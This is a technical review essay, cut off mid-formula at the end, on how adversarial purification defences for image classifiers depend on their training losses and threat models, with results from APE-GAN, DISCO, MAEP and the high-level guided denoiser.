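# How purification defences depend on their training loss, and why they fail against the Carlini-Wagner attack

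## Adversarial examples, purifiers and what the attacker knows

Adversarial purification is a method of protecting an image classifier against images that an attacker has altered to make it fail. A second network, the purifier, processes every incoming image first and tries to turn altered images back into ones that the classifier labels correctly. The appeal is largely practical. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* that designers can train a purifier without reference to any particular classifier or attack, and so can put it in front of an existing classifier without retraining anything. Whether purification works depends on how much the attacker knows about the purifier.

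### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes an image $x$, which to a computer is a long list of pixel values, and computes one score for each class it can recognise. These scores are the logits; $Z(x)_i$ stands for the logit of class $i$. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$f(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

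With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 0, the softmax gives roughly 88%, 12% and under 1%. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. Training lowers a loss $L(f(x), y)$, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that $f$ gives to the correct class $y$.

Most of the experiments use one of three datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, warn against evaluating a defence only on MNIST, the easiest of the three, because MNIST's security properties seem to differ from those of CIFAR-10.

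An adversarial example is an image $x'$ very close to a natural image $x$ that the classifier puts in the wrong class. The attacker chooses the wrong class in advance in a targeted attack and accepts any wrong class in an untargeted one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case, in which the network GoogLeNet classifies a panda as a gibbon after a perturbation about as large as the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

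Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes are enough by starting from a single linear unit with weights $w$. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ to the input changes the unit's output by $w^\top\eta$. If the attacker moves each of the $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with $n$, even though no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels, three colours), so moving each by 0.031 shifts the output by about 96 times the average weight. Real classifiers aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work, and the attack they built on that assumption succeeded.

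### How large a change counts as small

The size of the perturbation $\delta = x' - x$, its distortion, needs a measure. Two matter here:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, which adds up the changes across the whole image.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity limit of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker change every colour value by up to eight levels, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. This is the usual limit on CIFAR-10. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, pairs it with a limit of 0.3 on MNIST, or about 76 levels. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so people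 can read them through a good deal of noise. The same limit doesn't suit other images. When Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, applied it to small greyscale pictures of clothing, they found that even a human had trouble telling what some of them showed.

An L2 limit allows a different set of perturbations. *Purify++*, a 2023 paper on diffusion purifiers, uses *Purify++* (2023) the limit 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

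An attacker who spreads that budget evenly can move each value by only about two levels, but one who uses it all on a single value can move that value by half its range. Papers also measure L2 distortion differently. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, normalise it by the number of pixels, so their limit of 0.005 for one MNIST defence can't be compared directly with a plain L2 limit of 0.5.

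Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the system still classifies correctly. It can only be interpreted if the attack and the limit are stated. It is an upper bound on the system's accuracy against the best possible attack, because a weaker attack leaves more images correctly classified. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, whereas its designer has to show that no attack within the limit succeeds.

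### Two attacks that follow the gradient

Training computes how the loss changes with the network's weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. The attacker uses this gradient, $\nabla_x L$, to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel value to make the classifier do worse.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

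$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Each value moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, this made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the images. The method is fast but crude, because it assumes the loss changes linearly all the way to the limit, which may not be true.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

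$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the limit. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma et al., 2019) gives one colour level as a typical step size, with ten more steps than are needed to reach the limit, which is eighteen steps for a limit of 8/255. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the allowed region and may restart several times.

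In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much PGD's starting point matters by running it from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They found that the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But their classifiers had no purifier in front of them, and a purifier can spoil the gradients that PGD needs.

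Both methods fix a limit and raise the loss within it, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. All three need to differentiate a function, which is $f$ in the formulas above. An attacker who knows about a purifier can replace $f$ with another function.

### The purifier in front of the classifier

With a purifier $G$ in place, an image passes through two networks in turn:

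$$\text{image } x \;\longrightarrow\; \text{purifier } G \;\longrightarrow\; \text{classifier } f$$

The system outputs $f(G(x))$. The purifier can fail by leaving in too much of the perturbation, or by removing so much of the image that too little remains for the classifier to use.

Many purifiers come out of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator $g$ turns a random code $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real training data. Samangouei and colleagues give the standard objective:

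$$\min_g \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(g(z))\big)\big]$$

Training alternates between discriminator updates, which raise the objective by separating real images from generated ones more sharply, and generator updates, which lower it by making generated images harder to separate from real ones. In the ideal limit, the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones. GANs therefore looked promising for purification, because a generator that only produces images resembling clean data should be unable to reproduce an adversarial perturbation. However, the objective rewards realism, and a realistic image can still belong to the wrong class.

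Purifiers come in three main kinds:

- An image-to-image purifier takes the perturbed image as input and outputs a cleaned one in a single pass. Its designers may train it as an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, or as a GAN generator whose input is an image instead of a random code.
- A search-based purifier, such as Defense-GAN, has a generator trained on clean images and looks for the code $z$ whose image $g(z)$ lies closest to the input. It then hands $g(z)$ to the classifier in place of the original.
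- A diffusion purifier adds random noise to the image, enough to drown the perturbation but not the content. A diffusion model, trained to turn noise into images step by step, then removes the noise.

### Three attackers

In their work on networks that detect adversarial examples, Carlini and Wagner distinguished attackers with zero, limited and perfect knowledge of the defence. The same distinction applies to purifiers.

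| Attack | What the attacker knows | Function the attacker differentiates |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | The classifier and its weights; nothing about the purifier | $f(x)$ |
| Grey-box | The classifier, and the kind of purifier in use, but not the purifier's trained weights | $f(\tilde G(x))$, where $\tilde G$ is the attacker's own copy |
| Adaptive | The classifier and the purifier, with the weights of both | $f(G(x))$, exactly or through an approximation |

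In every case, the finished image $x'$ goes through the real pipeline, and $f(G(x'))$ decides whether the attack succeeded. An oblivious attacker therefore relies on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. A grey-box attacker also relies on it, but from a much closer starting point, because the copy $\tilde G$ resembles the real purifier. An adaptive attacker does not need transferability. Where the purifier makes random choices, Athalye and colleagues allow this attacker to know their distribution but not the particular draws. They also require an adaptive attack to be designed after the defence is complete, to exploit how that defence works, so running standard PGD on $f(G(x))$ may or may not be enough.

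The order of the rows matters when reading results, because stronger attackers can repeat any oblivious attack that succeeds. If an oblivious attack fails, we still don't know whether $f(G(x))$ has adversarial examples nearby, because the attack did not look for them.

Researchers disagree about which attacker to focus on. *FlowPure* (2025) reports good results against oblivious attacks but finds that every purifier in its comparison collapses under fully adaptive ones. It argues for more work on the oblivious setting, which it considers the realistic one. Athalye and colleagues hold that any compelling threat model should at least grant the attacker knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to query the system. The *FlowPure* position has some merit when an owner really can keep a purifier secret. But much of the protection then comes from the secrecy, and robust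 accuracy against an oblivious attack doesn't measure how much protection would remain if the attacker learned about the purifier.

### One word for two attacks

Papers don't agree on the names in the table. Athalye and colleagues complained in 2018 that earlier work used white-box, grey-box and black-box for slightly different settings, "often overloading the same word", and usage hasn't become much more consistent since. *Purify++* calls an attack on the bare classifier grey-box, *Language Guided Adversarial Purification* (2023) calls it preprocessor-blind, and *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) calls it black-box, even though the attacker may use the classifier's gradients. Samangouei and colleagues use black-box for an attacker who has no access to the classifier's parameters and must train a substitute.

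"White-box" is the most confusing term, because it sounds like the strongest test available but papers use it for attackers with different knowledge. Samangouei and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the classifier and every detail of the defence. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, use it for an attacker with complete access to the "target model", meaning the classifier behind their image-to-image purifier. They ran the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on that classifier alone and then purified the results. On CIFAR-10, purification reduced the error rate from 100% to 30.5%. The classifier gets 20.2% of clean images wrong anyway, so the purifier undid most of the damage.

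Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran the same kind of attack on the same defence and dataset, but differentiated through the purifier and classifier together, and succeeded every time. Both results can be correct, because Shen and colleagues measured how well perturbations made for $f$ still work after passing through $G$, while Carlini and Wagner searched for perturbations that fool $f(G(x))$.

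## Training losses that compare images

APE-GAN, the purifier on which Shen and colleagues and Carlini and Wagner reported such different results, learned from pairs of images. Each pair held an attacked image and its clean original, and the training loss measured how closely the purifier's output resembled the original. A loss of this kind does not use the classifier, so the defence relies on the classifier labelling similar images the same way.

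### How APE-GAN learns from pairs

Shen and colleagues made their pairs by running FGSM, the single-step attack, on each clean training image $x$ to get an attacked image $x'$. FGSM needs a classifier to attack, so the pairs depend on one even though the loss doesn't. The researchers then adjusted the generator $G$ to lower the average loss over all pairs. In the version for MNIST and CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers shrink the image and two more layers bring it back to full size. This loses some detail, but the classifier's error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images rose only from 9.9% to 10.3%.

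The generator's loss is a weighted sum of a pixel loss and a discriminator term:

$$l_{ape} = 0.7\, l_{mse} + 0.3\, l_{adv}$$

The pixel loss is the mean squared error over an image of width $W$ and height $H$:

$$l_{mse} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{i=1}^{W}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\big(x_{i,j} - G(x')_{i,j}\big)^2$$

Shen and colleagues borrowed squared error from image denoising and super-resolution because they viewed an adversarial perturbation as a special kind of noise. In those fields, squared error is known to produce blurry images, because when several clean images could plausibly lie behind one input, the output with the lowest expected error is their average.

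The discriminator term pushes the other way, towards outputs that look like real clean images. In terms of the discriminator's output $D$, it is

$$l_{adv} = \sum_{n}\big[1 - \log D(G(x'_n))\big]$$

A purified image that gets a probability of 90% adds about 1.1 to this sum, and one that gets 10% adds about 3.3.

For the discriminator's own loss, the standard GAN form, with purified images in place of generated ones, is

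$$l_d = -\sum_{n}\big[\log D(x_n) + \log\big(1 - D(G(x'_n))\big)\big]$$

The APE-GAN paper instead prints $\log D(G(x'_n))$ as the last term, which is probably a misprint. A discriminator trained on that version would do best by giving every image, clean or purified, a probability of one, so the generator would learn nothing from it. The printed loss also contradicts the min-max objective a page earlier, where that logarithm has a minus sign.

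The discriminator term can be much larger than the pixel loss, even though its weight is 0.3 and the pixel loss has a weight of 0.7. On CIFAR-10 the training attack moved each colour value by 0.1, so a generator that returned its input unchanged would have a squared error of about 0.01 per value, or 0.007 after weighting. An undecided discriminator, with $D = 0.5$, contributes about 0.21 after weighting, which is thirty times as much, even without the constant 1, which has no effect on training. But training updates the generator using the gradient of each term, not its value, so this comparison doesn't settle which term had more influence. Training the same network again with one term removed would help answer that. Shen and colleagues call the definition of the loss "critical" for performance, but they publish no run without the discriminator term, without the pixel loss or with other weights,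 so their error rates after purification can't be attributed to any one part of the method.

### What the training attack contributes

APE-GAN was trained only on FGSM images, with perturbations limited to 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on ImageNet. On MNIST, it worked much less well above the training limit. The error rate after purification was 2.8% for FGSM images at 0.3 and 21.0% at 0.4, although the classifier alone did about equally badly on both.

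Ho and Vasconcelos (2022), in *DISCO*, varied the training attack while keeping the loss and the network fixed. Their purifier, also called DISCO, learns from pairs as APE-GAN does but has no discriminator. An encoder describes each pixel's surroundings with 64 numbers. A second, smaller network then predicts each pixel's clean colour from the descriptions in the 3-by-3 neighbourhood centred on it. Ho and Vasconcelos reason that an attack nobody can see must leave the overall structure of the image alone, so the purifier only has to learn what small patches of natural images look like. This is much easier than learning whole images, and DISCO has only 1.6 million parameters.

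Its loss is the plain sum of absolute differences, the L1 distance:

$$L = \lVert G(x') - x \rVert_1$$

L1 has become a common choice. *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* (2023) uses it instead of squared error because of earlier results in image restoration. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, also found that it beat squared error for their purifiers, though they give no figures. One plausible reason is that the gradient of squared error shrinks with the error, while the gradient of absolute error stays the same size. An adversarial perturbation consists only of small errors, so training with squared error may leave part of it in place.

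Ho and Vasconcelos trained their main model on 50,000 pairs made with a 100-step PGD attack on a ResNet-18 classifier. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which they computed on a different classifier (WideResNet-28-10) without the purifier. Robust accuracy was 85.56%. It was 84.92% when the training pairs came from BIM, an iterated version of FGSM, and 77.13% when they came from FGSM itself. Training on FGSM pairs also lowered accuracy on clean images from 89.26% to 84.07%.

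On this evidence, training on FGSM images may have lowered APE-GAN's score by several points, independently of its loss. I would not rely on the exact number, because a DISCO trained on FGSM pairs from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, reached 86.16% on the same CIFAR-10 test.

### Six objectives on one classifier

Chen and Lu compare image losses most directly. They trained purifiers on six objectives, placed each purifier before the same WideResNet-28-10 classifier for CIFAR-10, and ran AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255. In the table, $E$ is the purifier's encoder half, $\lambda$ is a weight, and $M$ is a mask that keeps some image patches and blanks out the rest. All distances are L1.

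| Objective | Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | none | 94.78% | 0% |
| Purification loss (DISCO) | $\lVert G(x') - x \rVert$ | 89.26% | 85.33% |
| Purification loss plus clean-image term | $\lVert G(x') - x \rVert + \lVert G(x) - x \rVert$ | 94.74% | 82.73% |
| TRADES on pixels | $\lVert G(x) - x \rVert + \frac{1}{\lambda}\lVert G(x) - G(x') \rVert$ | 94.75% | 0.85% |
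| TRADES on latent codes | $\lVert G(x) - x \rVert + \frac{1}{\lambda}\lVert E(x) - E(x') \rVert$ | 94.64% | 38.16% |
| Masked modelling | $\lVert (1-M) \odot (G(M \odot x') - x) \rVert$, then $\lVert G(x') - x \rVert$ | 92.85% | 61.46% |
| MAEP | $\lVert M \odot (G(M \odot x') - x) \rVert + \lVert (1-M) \odot (G(M \odot x') - x) \rVert$ | 92.30% | 88.73% |

DISCO's training loss is computed only on attacked images, which lowers its accuracy on clean images by about five and a half points. Chen and Lu's explanation is that a clean image and its attacked version are nearly identical, so a purifier that has learned to subtract the perturbation from attacked images will subtract something similar from clean ones. To check this, they subtracted a PGD perturbation from each of a set of clean training images and classified the results using a ResNet-18 with no purifier. Its accuracy was 89.94%,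 against 95.16% on the unaltered images. This drop of 5.22 points is close to the one DISCO causes on clean images.

Adding a loss term for clean images repairs almost all of the damage but lowers robust accuracy by 2.6 points. Which of the two purifiers is better depends on how often anyone attacks the system.

TRADES is a method for training robust classifiers. Its loss has one term that rewards correct answers on clean images and another that penalises differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images. Chen and Lu adapted this loss to purifiers in two versions, one comparing pixels instead of predictions and the other comparing the encoder's internal codes. Neither worked well, and the pixel version left the classifier practically undefended.

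Masked modelling comes from the pre-training of vision networks. The purifier sees part of an attacked image and has to fill in the clean content of the hidden part. Afterwards it trains on the ordinary purification loss with the whole image in view. MAEP, the masked auto-encoder purifier that Chen and Lu propose, has no separate stages. One term covers the visible patches and the other covers the hidden ones, with half of the image hidden at a time. Because L1 distances simply add up over pixels, the two terms merge into one:

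$$L_{MAEP} = \lVert G(M \odot x') - x \rVert_1$$

In other words, MAEP trains on DISCO's loss with half of the input missing. At test time the purifier sees the whole image.

### Why TRADES on pixels may have failed

Chen and Lu conclude that TRADES does not help a purifier, but they do not explain the collapse to 0.85%. The explanation below is an inference from the formulas.

Take their own observation that a purifier tends to make the same correction to a clean image and to its attacked version. Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the perturbation, and suppose the purifier subtracts $t\delta$ from both, with $t = 0$ for no correction and $t = 1$ for a full one. The losses then become:

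- Purification loss: $(1-t)\lVert\delta\rVert$
- Purification loss plus clean-image term: $(1-t)\lVert\delta\rVert + t\lVert\delta\rVert = \lVert\delta\rVert$
- TRADES on pixels: $t\lVert\delta\rVert + \frac{1}{\lambda}\lVert\delta\rVert$

As the shared correction grows, the purification loss falls steadily, but adding the clean-image term makes the loss flat. Under TRADES on pixels, the loss rises, so it is lowest with no shared correction. The term that compares $G(x)$ with $G(x')$ doesn't affect this, because shifting both images equally leaves the distance between them unchanged.

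A purifier that does nothing would give the classifier's undefended results, 94.78% on clean images and 0% on attacked ones. The measured results, 94.75% and 0.85%, are very close to these.

This explanation must be incomplete, because all three losses reach zero for a purifier that restores attacked images perfectly and leaves clean ones unchanged, and the run with the clean-image term evidently got some way towards that. The formulas show where training is likely to drift early on, but it need not end there. The weight $\lambda$ also matters, because a large value would leave the only term containing the attacked image with almost no influence, and Chen and Lu don't report the value they used. Measuring how far $G(x')$ lies from $x'$ in the failed model would be a quick test of the explanation.

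### Differences that do not come from the loss

The masked-modelling run ends with training on the same loss as DISCO, but its robust accuracy is 24 points lower. The final loss can't explain this gap; the two purifiers have different networks, and only one was pre-trained. Chen and Lu also don't say which network they used for the clean-image and pixel TRADES objectives, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

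Results from Ho and Vasconcelos suggest how much these other choices matter. In their CIFAR-10 test, a plain auto-encoder reached 67.41% robust accuracy, 18 points below DISCO. LIIF, the image-interpolation network on which DISCO's design is based, reached only 0.22%, so the architecture does not purify images by itself. The choice of classifier also changed DISCO's accuracy by almost ten points, from 76.03% in front of the ResNet-18 that had supplied its training pairs to 85.56% in front of the WideResNet.

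MAEP's lead of 3.4 points over DISCO is small compared with swings of that size. It also disappears on CIFAR-100, where Chen and Lu measured 76.22% for MAEP and 76.91% for DISCO, although MAEP kept about four points more clean accuracy. The failure of TRADES on pixels is harder to explain as a side effect of something else.

Chen and Lu chose the oblivious setting because they considered it the practical one. The effect is visible in their CIFAR-100 results, where DISCO classified 76.91% of attacked images correctly but only 69.78% of clean ones. A competent attack on the whole pipeline would hold robust accuracy to 69.78% or lower, because an attacker can always submit the clean image unchanged.

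Robust accuracy is lower under attacks that take the purifier into account. Ho and Vasconcelos tested DISCO with BPDA, which runs the real purifier forwards but computes gradients through a differentiable stand-in. On CIFAR-10, with a VGG16 classifier, a single DISCO kept roughly 47% robust accuracy, and five copies in a row kept 57.77%. *PuriDefense* (2024) reports a significant drop for DISCO under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, when the attacker can query the system 2,500 times. Chen and Lu publish no adaptive-attack results for their six objectives, so the order in the table could change under such an attack.

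*Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) tests even less. It evaluates a single-layer auto-encoder against one setting of Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern made without the model's gradients, and leaves attackers who know about the auto-encoder to future work.

### Removing and adding terms in GAN purifiers

For a GAN purifier, the ablation missing from the APE-GAN paper does exist for a later design. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, trained a purifier on three terms: a discriminator term, a pixel loss and a feature loss, which compares a network's internal responses to the two images. Their discriminator term is a relativistic one. With $C$ for the discriminator's raw score and $\sigma$ for the function that turns a score into a probability, it is

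$$L_{adv} = -\log \sigma\big(C(G(x')) - C(x)\big)$$

The purified image has to look more real than its own clean original, where a standard GAN would judge it alone.

Naseer and colleagues then changed one part of the loss at a time. The relativistic term gave a more robust purifier than the standard one. Dropping the pixel loss reduced robustness only slightly, but without the feature loss, training never produced a useful purifier. They show these results in a chart and give no numbers in the text. They tested with a transfer attack on ImageNet pictures, computed on an ensemble of other classifiers, so the ablation covers only oblivious attackers.

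In this design, the pixel loss that Naseer and colleagues removed had a weight of only 0.01, compared with 1 for the feature loss, so its removal does not show that pixel losses hardly matter. In DISCO, a pixel loss is the only training loss.

They also varied the training images. A purifier trained on FGSM images did better than one trained to remove random noise, but worse than one trained on their own attack, which directly disturbs a network's internal responses. This agrees with the DISCO result on FGSM pairs.

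*Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) added a term to the training loss of two existing purifiers. One was a GAN purifier with an L1 pixel loss and a discriminator term, and the other was an auto-encoder. Both damage the image with random masks and noise, then rebuild it. The new term is the classifier's error on the rebuilt image. On CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255 with gradients averaged over the random choices (EOT), robust accuracy rose from 59.57% to 72.85% for the GAN purifier and from 44.73% to 59.18% for the auto-encoder. The gains can't be attributed to the new term alone, because the extra training also introduced FGSM images, which were not used to train the original purifiers.

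The pixel loss in their formula compares the output with the attacked image $x'$ rather than the clean one, so it pulls the purifier towards restoring the perturbation. Lin and colleagues accept this, relying on the masks and noise to destroy the perturbation and on the classifier term to limit how much of it can come back.

Other defences keep the clean image as the target but add more terms to the pixel loss. *Adversarial Purification through Representation Disentanglement* (2021) sums four losses, one each for latent codes, features, pixels and the discriminator. *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* adds a feature loss to its L1 loss, on the grounds that attacked and clean images often have very similar pixels but produce very different responses inside the classifier. When an attack can change each colour value by at most 8/255 (about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1), a purifier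 that returns its input unchanged is already within that distance of the clean image at every value.

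## Training losses that compare the classifier's responses

A purifier that left the whole perturbation in the image would have a low pixel loss but no value as a defence. Several research groups therefore use a classifier in the training loss. They pass the purified and clean images through the classifier, or a similar network, and train the purifier to make the two sets of responses similar.

### Why small pixel errors become large logit errors

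Take the linear unit that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples, and give it an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which is 150,528 values. Let its output be the lead of the correct class over its closest rival, meaning the difference between their logits. Every weight has a size of 0.01, and some are positive and some negative. An attacker with a limit of 8/255 moves each value against the sign of its weight, which cuts the lead by

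$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 47$$

Suppose a purifier removes 90% of the perturbation from every value. This leaves less than one colour level of perturbation in any value and cuts the L1 pixel loss by 90%. But the remaining perturbation still reduces the correct class's lead by about 4.7, which is more than its entire lead of 2 in the earlier example with logits of 5, 3 and 0.

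Random noise does much less harm. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that its expected effect on a unit like this is zero, because the contributions of the individual values tend to cancel. If each value moves up or down by the full 8/255 at random, the typical shift is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.12$$

A purifier that replaced the perturbation with random noise of the same size would not reduce the pixel loss, but it would protect the classifier's decision almost completely. The purifier that removed 90% of the perturbation leaves a logit error 39 times as large as the random noise would. To get the error that low, it would have to remove about 99.7% of the perturbation.

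The general relation is short. Write $r = G(x') - x$ for the error that remains after purification. Then

$$|w^\top r| \le \max_i |w_i| \cdot \lVert r \rVert_1$$

The right-hand side is the L1 pixel loss times a constant, so lowering the pixel loss lowers an upper bound on the logit error. But an error aligned with the weights reaches that bound, and what remains of an adversarial perturbation tends to be aligned with them. A loss on the logits measures the left-hand side directly, so it ignores any pixel error, however large, whose effects on the logits cancel.

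### One denoiser, four losses

Real classifiers have many layers, so experiments are needed to show whether the same thing happens in them. Liao, Liang and colleagues ran the cleanest test in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). They trained one purifier on ImageNet pictures several times, changing only the loss.

The purifier is a U-Net, an auto-encoder with extra connections that carry fine detail directly from the shrinking half to the expanding half. It estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the input. The result goes to Inception v3, a pre-trained classifier whose weights stay fixed. Liao and colleagues made 210,000 attacked training images from 30,000 clean ones. They used FGSM and its iterated form on three classifiers, separately and together, with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 16/255.

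In the table, $h(x)$ is the responses of Inception v3's topmost convolutional layer, and $Z(x)$ is its logits. All distances are L1. The paper describes the class-label loss only in words, as the classifier's own training loss, so the table shows the usual formula for that loss. The last two columns give accuracy at 16/255. The first is for attacks against classifiers that were also used to produce training images, including Inception v3, and the second is for attacks against Inception v4, which was not used to produce any.

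| Version | Loss | Clean | Known classifiers attacked | Unseen classifier attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | none | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Pixel | $\lVert G(x') - x \rVert$ | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Feature | $\lVert h(G(x')) - h(x) \rVert$ | 76.1% | 67.4% | 71.8% |
| Logit | $\lVert Z(G(x')) - Z(x) \rVert$ | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| Class label | $-\log f(G(x'))_y$ | 74.9% | 73.2% | 71.1% |

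Moving the comparison from the pixels to the top convolutional layer improved performance by more than 53 points on attacks against the known classifiers. With the pixel loss, the purifier was no better than having no defence. The improvement was smaller on the unseen classifier, about 16 points, partly because the attacks in that case did less damage to begin with.

Liao and colleagues regard the differences among the feature, logit and class-label versions as insignificant. They chose the logit version as their default because it balanced accuracy on clean and attacked images well. They don't discuss why, at the lower limit of 4/255, the class-label version classified attacked images slightly better than clean ones, 75.8% against 74.9%. Removing perturbations can't explain that. The perturbation may contain information about the true class, which a purifier trained on labels learned to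 use. The paper mentions this effect, known as label leaking, when it introduces FGSM.

### Less pixel error, lower accuracy

Liao and colleagues also trained a plain auto-encoder on the pixel loss, and in their results a lower pixel error did not mean higher accuracy. On attacks against the known classifiers at 16/255, the U-Net had less than half the auto-encoder's pixel error (0.0164 against 0.0360) but classified only 13.8% of the images correctly, compared with 36.7% for the auto-encoder. At 4/255, the auto-encoder's outputs were twice as far from the clean images as the attacked images were, yet it raised accuracy from 14.5% to 51.4%.

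The linear example suggests why. An auto-encoder's compression destroys fine detail, including the perturbation. The resulting error is large but has no particular tendency to line up with the classifier's weights. The U-Net starts from the attacked image and subtracts the perturbation it predicts, so any part it fails to predict remains in the image. The auto-encoder's compression also reduces accuracy on clean images, which fell to 58.3%.

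To follow the error through the classifier, Liao and colleagues measured the relative change in the responses at each layer $l$,

$$E_l = \frac{\lVert f_l(\hat x) - f_l(x) \rVert}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert}$$

where $f_l$ gives the responses of layer $l$ and $\hat x$ is the purified image. They averaged this over 30 attacked images. After purification by the pixel version, the error started small and grew from layer to layer, until at the top it was close to that of the unpurified attack. They call this error amplification. With the logit version, the error at the top was close to what ordinary random noise causes.

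The logit version achieved this even though its output images had more pixel noise than the attacked images. Liao and colleagues plotted the perturbation that the purifier subtracted against the true one and fitted a line. The slope was below 1 for the pixel version, which removed only part of the perturbation. For the logit version, the slope was above 1, with a wide scatter around the line. They conclude that the logit purifier partly removes the perturbation and partly adds a helpful one of its own. The logit loss allows this because it ignores errors that cancel out. Nobody can therefore judge such a purifier by how clean its images look. For a similar reason, *Divide and Conquer* (2025), a paper on diffusion purifiers, measures distance in the classifier's feature space instead of in pixels.

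Pixel losses can still work. DISCO and MAEP, trained with only an L1 pixel loss, both exceeded 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against oblivious attacks, though at half the perturbation limit and on much smaller images. DISCO predicts each pixel's colour from scratch, whereas the U-Net starts from the attacked image and corrects it. I suspect the U-Net's design explains much of the 13.8%.

### Attacks that left the denoiser out

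Liao and colleagues call their attacks on the known classifiers white-box, but acknowledge in a footnote that these are oblivious attacks in Carlini and Wagner's terminology. Athalye and Carlini later attacked the purifier and classifier together and reduced accuracy to 0% (*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2018).

The guided denoiser generalised well within the oblivious setting. Liao and colleagues trained a logit version with Inception v3 and put it in front of a different classifier, a ResNet. Accuracy at 16/255 was 71.7% on the attacks from their first test set, compared with 72.9% for a version trained with the ResNet itself. They also trained a denoiser on 750 of the ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250, where it raised accuracy on the same kind of attack from 15.3% to 65.7%.

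Liao and colleagues also entered the feature version in a public contest of attacks and defences that Google Brain organised in 2017. Their entry combined four classifiers, each with its own purifier, and came first among 107 teams. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) explains that the organisers first ran every attack on a secret set of images and then ran every defence on the results. No attack could therefore be adapted to the defence it faced. Kurakin and colleagues agree with the footnote that denoising can work in practice against attackers who don't know about it but has failed against those who do.

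### A comparison that does not depend on an attack

The advantage of comparing responses might then be an artefact of weak attacks. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem because it compares losses using a mathematical guarantee instead of an attack.

Their defence uses randomised smoothing. The system adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the most common class gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up a share $p_B$, then no perturbation with an L2 size below

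$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

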